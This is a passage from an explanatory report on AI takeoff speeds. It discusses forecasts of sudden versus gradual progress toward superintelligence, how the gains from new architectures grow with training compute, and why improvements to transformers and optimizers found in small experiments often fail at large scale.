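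Steady technical progress could still have sudden economic effects. One reader of the exchange, who expects any new paradigm to improve continually, noted that people have to check an AI's work for as long as it makes costly mistakes. The cost of a task can't fall below the cost of checking it, but the checking cost disappears almost at once when the AI becomes reliable enough to go unchecked. Christiano had rejected a similar argument in *Takeoff speeds*. He expects humans to be adding only a little to a process's output by the time they drop out of it entirely, so removing them won't cause a sudden jump in productivity.

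### Evolution's small steps

Another reader argued for gradual progress from the way the brain evolved. Evolution makes only small changes to what already exists, so the brain's algorithm must either consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared or be simple enough for evolution to have found it in about one step. The reader thought the second possibility implausible and concluded that researchers who rediscover the innovations one by one should get useful results along the way. The reader admitted that a single innovation might still supply most of the value.

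Byrnes replied that this doesn't affect his claim, which is only about the work that remains after the first impressive result. He also doesn't expect engineers to improve language models by adding brain components one at a time. He thinks the cortex matters most, and that AI researchers already know about the other useful components, such as learning from errors in predicted reward. The reader answered that this explains why the first impressive result would take a lot of work, but not why superintelligence would take so little more.

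A third participant compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from simpler machines that each worked, but someone copying a finished engine may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Rat brains may already contain all the fundamental ideas. In that case, evolution had to grow extra blood vessels and prevent brain cancer to get from rats to humans, while a researcher could make the same step by changing one number and buying more chips.

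The steam engine comparison is a good answer to the evolutionary argument. Evolution shows that a path of useful steps exists, but researchers may not follow it. Christiano's own reply about chimpanzees also weakens the evolutionary argument. Evolution could favor a change because it helped an early mammal find food, but the same change may be worth nothing to a company that already has language models.

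### Whether a better architecture exists, and who finds it

Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments for gradual arrival don't depend on doubting that a much better architecture exists, though some people's do. Greenblatt put about 65% on language models being the main route to AGI, or at least to the full automation of AI research, if AGI comes before 2035. That leaves about a third for other routes, and he says his forecast of a slower takeoff doesn't depend strongly on the figure. Byrnes's argument from the cortex therefore answers people who doubt that a better architecture exists, but it gives little evidence about how suddenly one would arrive.

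Other people think AI systems will discover the next architecture themselves. Byrnes disagrees because he expects language models to remain research tools, like Google or the programming libraries AI researchers use. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel is also sceptical that a million copies of an automated researcher will work out how to learn efficiently from experience. He finds it odd to expect this of systems that lack that basic ability themselves, when humans have struggled with the problem for most of a century. The argument that early versions are weak applies whether humans or AI systems find the architecture, though automated research could shorten the time between a weak version and a strong one.

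### How likely Greenblatt thinks a jump is

Greenblatt attached conditions to his estimates of 3% and 10%, and he gave a third figure for a longer period.

| Event | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks | The team has less computing power than 32 H100s. No larger, better-equipped group has created powerful AI first. Other groups are not deliberately holding back for a sustained period, for example because of government policy. | About 3% |
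| A paradigm shift or sudden algorithmic advance brings a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress | It happens before AI can fully automate AI research. | About 10% |
| The same kind of jump | It happens at any time before extreme superintelligence. | About 20% |

He warned that his 400-fold figure for two years of progress may mean little if current methods have limits that more compute can't overcome. At 15-fold growth a year, a 400-fold jump equals 2.2 years of progress. The 20% includes the 10%, so he considers a jump after full automation about as likely as one before it. He thinks that more compute, researchers and automation all make such a jump more plausible, and that people in AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility.

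These are guesses, and Greenblatt said the 3% in particular was not very stable. In a formal forecast, he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who find the event more likely. Christiano isn't certain of a gradual takeoff either. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

Greenblatt's "slower" takeoff lasts from about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. He thinks it could also go faster without any new architecture. He estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute currently improves language models by about one standard deviation of human performance, roughly the gap between an average person and someone better than 84% of people. If that gain rose to between four and six standard deviations once AI reached human level, AI could pass through the whole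 human range in months, or possibly weeks.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), published in April 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly below 30%. Earlier automation would leave less time for the kind of jump he had given a 10% chance, and what happens afterwards would matter more. In the 2026 podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he and Patel debated that later period and whether human-level AI could lead to tens of billions of superintelligences within about a year. Patel had long doubted this because he expected shortages of compute and of data from human experts to slow progress.

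## How the gain from a better architecture changes with compute

The advantage of a new architecture can depend on the size of the training run, though the example so far used a 100-fold gain for runs of every size. An architecture that saves little compute on a few chips may save a great deal in a full data center, and a small test would then understate what it could do.

### Deriving the gain

Suppose the old method's error falls with training compute C as a1·C^(−α1), and the new method's error as a2·C^(−α2). The constants a1 and a2 set the height of each curve, and the exponents α1 and α2 set how steeply it falls. If a developer trains the new method with compute C, the old method needs some larger amount C′ to reach the same error:

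a1·C′^(−α1) = a2·C^(−α2)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a1/a2)^(1/α1) · C^(α2/α1)

The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C:

G(C) = (a1/a2)^(1/α1) · C^(α2/α1 − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's exponent is a third larger, the gain grows as C^0.33, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about ten. If the new method's exponent is smaller, the gain shrinks as compute increases.

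The formula leaves out irreducible error, the constant E in the earlier scaling law. If both methods have the same irreducible error, the formula still holds once E is subtracted from both curves. But if the old method has a higher irreducible error, then once the new method's error falls to that level, no amount of compute lets the old method match it, and the gain has no finite value.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

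The best-known estimate of progress in algorithms assumes that gains don't depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a scaling law to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, with an extra term that increased the effective data and parameters each year. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to a gain of around 22,000-fold.

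Anson Ho and his co-authors warned against taking this figure literally. They saw no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they noted that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. Their 7.2-fold estimate for the transformer has a similar weakness. They assumed that the transformer lowers the removable error by the same proportion, about 4.6%, at every scale, so the estimate barely changes with compute, from 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. They also tried formulas in which the exponents could change over time. These fitted almost equally well, so they could not tell from the historical data whether the gains depended on scale.

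Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to explain the 22,000-fold figure by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same error.

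Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the simple nonlinear step between layers) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a steady range. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make the modern transformer 3.55 times as efficient as a 2017-style one, but when the researchers changed all the components at once, the gain was only 1.33-fold. They suspect that each set of components works best together, so putting one old part into a modern design causes an extra loss of efficiency.

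At this scale the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Gundlach's group multiplied this by other researchers' estimates of the gains from better data (3-fold), an architecture called mixture-of-experts (2-fold), and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold). The combined gain was about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### LSTMs against transformers

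To look for the missing factor, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. As compute increased, the transformer's error fell more steeply than the LSTM's. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 analysis by the research group Forethought, gives the gains from an earlier version of the researchers' paper. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. It was 91-fold when extrapolated to the scale at which Google introduced the transformer in 2017.

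If the gain rises from 6-fold to 28-fold when compute increases a hundredfold, it grows as C^0.33, where C is compute and the exponent is ln(28/6) / ln(100). If that continued to 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain would be almost 30,000-fold. The latest version of the paper gives nearly the same growth rate, with fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer. The table uses the paper's rounded constants in the formula, with the irreducible error of 1.9 subtracted.

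| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable error, LSTM | Removable error, 2017-style transformer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3.9 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 | 2.3 | 29 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.8 | 1.2 | 280 |
| 10²³ | 1.1 | 0.67 | 2,700 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.72 | 0.36 | 26,000 |

The last three rows are extrapolations. The curves cross at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, and the LSTM would do better in any smaller run. A researcher who compared the two architectures in such small runs would have seen no reason to switch.

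The other large gain that grew with scale came from a scaling recipe, the settings that make a large run work. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended that developers use most extra compute to add parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that the amount of training data should grow about as fast as the number of parameters. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gain from this correction was only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and 130-fold at 10²⁶. A mistake in the settings for a new architecture could likewise go unnoticed in small runs and remove much of the architecture's advantage in the largest ones.

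At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale the paper uses for 2023, switching from the LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule gives a 352-fold gain. Multiplying by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else brings the total to about 3,360-fold. The switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose gains grow with scale, make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The total differs considerably between versions of the paper, and the abstract for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, gives 6,930-fold for the same period.

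### Why the extrapolation is doubtful

The LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a figure for 10²⁶ extends the curve by more than nine powers of ten, and small errors in the slope lead to large errors in the result. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, read the earlier results as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Those two points imply that the gain grows as compute to the power 0.42, which would make it about 240,000-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 30,000-fold. Gundlach's group also tested how much their own 3,360-fold total depends on the slope. When they held the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

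Better settings might also have made the LSTM's error fall faster. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach's group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. On the other hand, the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably have a larger advantage on longer texts.

One rough check from outside these experiments comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found in 2020 that a 2017 transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a 2014 translation model. This is close to the 91-fold gain extrapolated for 2017, but the task was different, and other methods had also improved in those three years. A similar check is unlikely for the largest runs, because testing a 30,000-fold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP would require training an LSTM with 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 6,000 times the compute of the largest known training run.

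Ho thinks scale-dependent gains and better data are both important in explaining fast measured progress, but he doesn't consider the paper decisive. He points out that AI improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent gains do.

All these gains are also measured by errors in predicting text. Many of a model's abilities now come from later training, in which it attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Forethought expects this training to depend on scale too, because a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. But it found no conclusive evidence, and nobody has measured a curve for these methods comparable to the one for predicting text.

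### The disputed gain from mixture-of-experts

The transformer's advantage grew with compute, but one case is a weak guide to the next architecture. The best candidate for a second is the mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that contains many small subnetworks called experts. It sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation. DeepSeek's V3 uses this design.

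Gundlach's group estimated from earlier research that mixture-of-experts improves training efficiency by at most twofold, and treated the gain as constant. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain increases with compute, one estimating it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but both are well above twofold.

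Part of the disagreement may come from how much data researchers train each model on. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post announcing the MIT paper, pointed to results from January 2025 in which each model was trained on the amount of data that suited it. A model that used one in eight of its experts had a threefold gain over an ordinary transformer, and one that used one in thirty-two had a sixfold gain. The first needed three times as many tokens per active parameter as the ordinary transformer, and the second needed six times as many. Studies that train both kinds of model on the same amount of data will therefore tend to miss part of the gain.

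The dispute also affects estimates of how fast algorithms have improved. If mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold efficiency gain over ordinary transformers, they show no progress over time against that baseline. Compared with LSTMs, the same models appear to become 63% more efficient every year, only because training runs are getting bigger. Measured progress can therefore be fast even without new ideas.

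### Byrnes's tally

Byrnes uses the MIT results to argue that most of the improvement in a learning algorithm comes at the start. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than 10-fold since 2018, not counting the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes two- to threefold to mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold to five smaller changes, and perhaps twofold to techniques the MIT group didn't test. The total improvement averages about 30% a year.

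The tally excludes better data, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can use at once), tuning for particular hardware, and training that changes what a model can do after it has learned to predict text. Byrnes checks his estimate against nanochat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's small model, which matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, learning algorithms for 5 and hardware tuning for 2.5. He chose these factors, which multiply to 600, to show that his account is possible, and other divisions would also work.

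If he is right, researchers get close to the best efficiency of a method fairly soon after they find it, so a new architecture wouldn't need a long series of discoveries to become powerful. This would count against Greenblatt's expectation that an early version would be about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain and would take years to improve.

One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the MIT group hadn't tested, including Muon, a method of adjusting parameters during training that may give about a twofold gain by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques came after the period the group studied. Another commenter said the experiments were too small to detect improvements that matter mainly at large scale, and Byrnes agreed that inaccuracies were likely. The larger estimates for mixture-of-experts challenge Byrnes's tally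 even more directly. Replacing his threefold gain with a 7-fold one would raise the tally to about 20-fold, and a 20-fold gain would raise it to 60-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate of overall progress. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. That figure includes the later training that Byrnes leaves out, and it is based on tests of ability, on which better data can raise scores. It can therefore be correct even if the core algorithm has changed little. Byrnes says he is no expert and has never trained a language model, so his tally is best read as a rough reconstruction from other people's measurements.

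### Finding an architecture late

Training runs were small in 2017, and the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew only as companies bought more chips over the following years. If a successor's advantage over the transformer grew as steeply with compute, developers would already have the chips and could get the whole gain in one training run.

Suppose a new architecture shows only a twofold gain over the transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the gain grows with training compute C as C^0.33, it will be about 9-fold at 10²², 40-fold at 10²⁴ and more than 300-fold at 5 × 10²⁶, the size of the largest known training run. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a 300-fold gain equals about two years of progress, while a gain that stays at twofold equals about three months. The developer can use the intermediate runs to find out whether the gain grows, and even the one at 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a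 five-hundredth of the compute of the full-scale run.

Forethought points out that finding such an architecture later makes its effect larger. An algorithm that would give a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain if found later and used with much more compute. But each year of delay has a moderate effect. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and the gain grows as C^0.33, the gain on arrival increases about 1.7-fold for each year of delay. This adds about a fifth of a year of ordinary progress to the jump, so a ten-year delay would add about two years.

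Growing compute also makes a good architecture harder to miss. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer would then have perhaps a 100-fold advantage over the LSTM, so researchers would notice it without much skill or luck. A single H100 can run a test at 10²⁰ FLOP in about three days, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at that scale is 280-fold on the extrapolated curve. If researchers had already tried an architecture that much better than today's transformer, someone with one chip could probably have seen the difference. An undiscovered architecture must therefore be one that nobody has tried in a working form, or one whose advantage appears only in larger runs.

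Gundlach's group worries about the second possibility, since an algorithm might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reports that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and confirm. Large developers may therefore be more likely than small groups to discover such an architecture.

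The same evidence makes past progress look slower than the 22,000-fold estimate implies. Using the earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought puts the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with growing training compute, but only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed level, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain would still have come from the switch to the transformer, so researchers would have had few other large improvements to find.

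People disagree about what this means for future progress. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought that AI systems improving their own software would make slow progress without more chips, because most software improvements have been small. Another replied that if two changes had produced 91% of the gains, nobody could know what a third would do. Forethought thinks the evidence could support either view. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than people believed, but the range of useful algorithms may be different at scales nobody has reached.

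The evidence fits a jump from a new architecture at a large lab better than one at a small group. If the gain grows with compute as C^0.33, a developer using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gets about 30 times the gain of a group using 2 × 10²² FLOP, the amount Byrnes thinks human-level AI will need. His forecast requires an architecture that is already vastly better than the transformer at that smaller amount of compute.

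## Why improvements found at small scale often fail at large scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, but most proposed improvements to the transformer look good in the small experiments that introduce them, and then their benefit shrinks or disappears in larger ones. This gives developers a reason to distrust any new design that has worked only on a few chips. How much it counts against a sudden jump depends on why the improvements fail, and they fail for several separate reasons.

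### Attention and its cheaper replacements

Researchers have put much of their effort into replacing attention, the part of the transformer that lets it use earlier text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and adds up those tokens' values, giving the closest matches the most weight. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

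Linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba avoid these comparisons by keeping a running summary of fixed size. In the simplest version the summary is a table of numbers, S, which the model updates at each token t and then reads:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t·k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t·q_t

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and y is the output. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text gets. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that after about 32,000 tokens, one layer of full attention needs 512 MiB of memory, while a layer of Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention that can also erase old entries, needs about 1 MiB. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything, so these models struggle to copy or recall exact details from long texts.

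### Two large tests of transformer modifications

The best-known test of whether small improvements survive in new settings is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021). The researchers applied more than 40 published modifications, one at a time, to a transformer with 223 million parameters. They trained every version on the same data with nearly the same settings, then compared the versions on tasks such as summarization and translation.

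Most modifications did not help. Those that did were usually minor, like a new activation function, made the model slower or larger, or came from the same codebase the researchers were using. To check their own code, the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review it, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. The test did identify at least one technique that later mattered, mixture-of-experts, which many of the largest models now use.

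Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer ideas and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They tested 19 modifications against a standard transformer, which they trained three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. Six modifications beat it by more than chance variation, six did worse and seven made no clear difference. After a stricter correction for running so many tests, only two improvements remained, and one made training fail at 3 billion parameters. The other raised the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3% to 49.2%.

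Neither study tuned the settings separately for each modification. This is a fair way to find changes that are easy to adopt, but it favours the standard transformer, whose settings researchers have refined for years. Some of the modifications that failed might therefore have worked with better settings.

### Weak baselines

Inventors often make the opposite mistake, carefully tuning their own method but comparing it with an untuned standard method. The clearest evidence comes from optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters based on its errors. Optimizers are distinct from architectures, but researchers judge both with the same kind of experiment.

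Researchers have claimed that several optimizers train models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that many of the papers making such claims used an AdamW baseline with settings taken from GPT-3. In a model with 100 million parameters, correcting only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as the advantage claimed for the alternatives.

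Wen and his co-authors tuned the optimizer AdamW and ten alternatives equally thoroughly. The best alternatives trained models 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. From a fitted curve, they predicted that Muon, the best known alternative, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Comparisons made partway through training can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end.

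Tuning the baseline better doesn't always remove the whole gain. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) concludes that careful baseline tuning eliminates about 90% of the advantage of a modification to the Muon optimizer in small models. The remaining advantage grew with model size, from about 10% to 21% of the original gap as active parameters increased eightfold.

Small tuning errors matter so much because error falls slowly with compute. If the error L falls as C^(−α), a small change in error corresponds to a change in compute of

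dC/C = −(1/α)·dL/L

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that when the scaling exponent α is 0.05, a 2% difference in error looks like a 40% difference in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore create an apparent breakthrough or hide a real one.

### Settings that change with size

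Qiu's group also disputes the conclusion that the new optimizers stop helping in larger models. The best settings change as a model grows, and searching for them again at full size would take too much compute. When the researchers used the right rules to adjust the settings for model size, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared.

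The rules for the learning rate come from maximal update parametrization, or μP, which accounts for a network's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next. Each value is a sum of d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only as √d. To keep the sum's size steady as d grows, the starting weights should shrink as 1/√d. Training updates, however, change the products in the same direction, so their effect on the sum grows as d. With AdamW, the learning rate should therefore shrink as 1/d.

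If a developer tunes AdamW on a network 512 numbers wide and then trains one 8,192 wide, the learning rate for most layers should fall 16-fold. With Muon, the learning rate depends on the ratio of a layer's outputs to its inputs, so it should not change for layers with as many outputs as inputs. Qiu and colleagues say that some large studies of Muon used AdamW's rule, which in this example would set the learning rate for those layers 16 times too low.

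The method lets developers tune a small model and use the same settings on one that is orders of magnitude larger. But the derivation describes infinitely wide networks, and with some optimizers the best learning rate still changes as networks of realistic width get wider. Depth and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) need separate rules. Researchers must also rederive the rules for each new method, although this took only a few lines of algebra for the optimizers in this study. Good settings also can't preserve a design's advantage if that advantage really does shrink with size.

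### Assumptions that stop helping

An architecture has built-in assumptions about its data. A convolution, for example, combines each item with its neighbours, on the assumption that nearby items matter most. The model then doesn't have to learn this pattern, which helps a lot when data is scarce. With plenty of data, a more flexible model can learn both the pattern and its exceptions.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compares vision models by how closely their internal activity matches that of the primate visual system. Convolutional networks matched it well even before training. More flexible designs needed more data to catch up, but the convolutional networks' early advantage eventually shrank with training on large datasets.

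*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training more than 100 language models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. At about 16 million parameters, a design based on lightweight convolutions had nearly the same error as the ordinary transformer, 2.50 against 2.47. At between 2 and 3 billion parameters, the gap was much wider, 1.75 against 1.49. Performer, an early form of linear attention, had a higher error than the transformer from the start and improved more slowly. Between two of the larger sizes, its error fell 2.7%, while the transformer's fell 8.4%.

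Some architectures beat the ordinary transformer at particular sizes, but none improved faster than it did as compute grew. All ten used the same training procedure, so part of the transformer's lead may again come from settings already known to suit it. But settings probably don't explain all of a gap that widens this much over a hundredfold increase in size.

### Training failures, task scores and time

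Larger models can fail in ways that small ones don't. When Zhao and colleagues moved up to 3 billion parameters, three of the 12 modifications they tried made training diverge, meaning the calculations broke down and the model stopped learning. One of the three had passed their strictest test at 1.2 billion parameters. It failed from all three random starting points, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

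A new method can also gain an advantage at scale because the older one becomes unstable. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW becomes unstable when developers process very large batches of text before each adjustment to the model, while Muon continues to work. Large batches benefit large training runs by keeping more chips busy, but a test with small batches would not show this advantage of Muon.

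Even when a large run finishes with a lower error, the model may be no better at useful tasks. In the 2026 tests, replacing part of the attention calculation with a function called a sigmoid raised the error in predicting text by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark scores by 16 percentage points. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Muon. When the initial training used enough data, models trained with AdamW did better than those trained with Muon after further training on specific tasks. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon with less data per parameter.

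Finally, a method can need fewer training steps or operations and still take longer. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that in small models on one chip, Muon's own calculations took more than half the training time, so AdamW was faster on language in elapsed time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers*, a 2026 study of image and video-style generators from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon kept its advantage per step, but the extra calculation cancelled some or all of it. Better code can reduce this overhead, and Wen and colleagues cite work that brought it below 10%. Linear attention has a similar problem, because chips often spend more time moving its data than calculating.

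### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

The Chinese developer MiniMax (2025) ran into several of these problems with MiniMax-Text-01, a model that combined full attention with a form of linear attention called Lightning Attention. In small versions and on the standard benchmarks of the time, the combination looked as good as full attention. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several separate facts.

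The company designed new tests for this weakness and improved the mixture until it seemed to match full attention. It still didn't know whether these tests would predict performance at even larger scale, or whether the mixture had other weaknesses. It had also discovered serious problems with numerical precision only later, while training another model, M1. Measuring a difference reliably took more compute on harder tasks, so tests that used little compute became less useful as tasks got harder.

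MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer for M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters according to Raschka in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. The company had also tried to convert a partly trained model to sliding-window attention, where each token can use only recent text. The model performed worse as texts got longer, apparently because it had learned early in training to rely on distant text and could not easily relearn.

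MiniMax said it was still working on more efficient attention and expected the benefits to grow as texts got longer. Some readers nevertheless concluded that the approach had failed for good. tscholak, whose team builds mixed models, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had never claimed this. By May 2026, MiniMax was preparing a model called M3 with a new sparse attention mechanism, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

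### Hybrids at large scale

Models that replace attention entirely have stayed small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that models built on Mamba and two similar designs have under 15 billion parameters. By contrast, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 are hybrids, which keep full attention in a minority of layers and use linear or sliding-window attention in the rest.

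Hybrids work because full attention and recurrent layers are good at different things. Full attention can look up an exact detail, while recurrent layers such as Gated DeltaNet can track a value that changes step by step, like a variable in a program. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) concludes that linear attention also helps construct the query that full attention then uses to search the text.

In the most careful large comparison, Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo Hybrid. It is nearly identical to the transformer Olmo 3, except that Gated DeltaNet replaces sliding-window attention in three-quarters of the layers. The hybrid reached the same error with 35% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It reached the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, a gain of about 2. After the first stage of training, it was worse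 at code and general question answering, but it caught up on most tests after the next stage.

The table gives approximate training compute for four hybrids whose developers have published enough detail, assuming six operations per active parameter per token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) provides the figures for the smallest Nemotron model, and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) provide those for the others.

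| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.05% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 3.5 billion | 25 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3% |

Only six of Nemotron 3 Nano's 52 layers use full attention, so most of the replacement has been kept at a much larger scale. Nvidia reports that Ultra matches the accuracy of leading open models and generates text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast. It ran Ultra and its rivals on different serving software, which may explain some of the speed difference. At one point during training, the error began to diverge, and switching to more precise arithmetic did not fix it.

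These models show that attention replacements can work at scale when developers combine them with standard attention. The combination mostly reduces the cost of running the model, especially on long texts. Even Olmo Hybrid's twofold gain in training equals only about three months of progress at the rate used earlier.

### What a high failure rate implies

A developer who hears of a promising small experiment should expect the gain to shrink at larger scale. This makes new capabilities more likely to arrive gradually, because a sensible developer will train several models of increasing size before paying for a full-scale run, and people could study each of these weaker versions.

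It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will ever find a far better architecture. Suppose each new idea independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a major breakthrough. Any particular idea will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 ideas succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The two studies of transformer modifications tested too few ideas to measure odds this low. Even if none of their roughly 60 modifications was a major breakthrough, the true rate could still be as high as 5%.

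The studies also tested mostly small changes to the transformer. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out state-space models and linear attention, and nobody has tested the kind of brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects. The results are therefore weak evidence about an architecture that would replace the transformer, just as a survey of changes to the LSTM would have been weak evidence about the transformer.

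A method can still be adopted for very large models after a discouraging trend in small ones. Muon's advantage seemed to be disappearing at 1.2 billion parameters, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2 used it to train on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden rise in error, and that DeepSeek adopted it for V4. Adoption doesn't prove that Muon saved compute.

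A small correction can also turn a failure into a success. Hybrids with very short attention windows used to perform badly. For its MiMo-V2-Flash model, the Chinese company Xiaomi added a learned setting that lets a token give little or no attention to the text in its window. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the hybrid then matched or beat full attention. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of a system that works only once its builders learn of batch normalization, but Xiaomi's correction brought the hybrid roughly level with existing models rather than far ahead of them.

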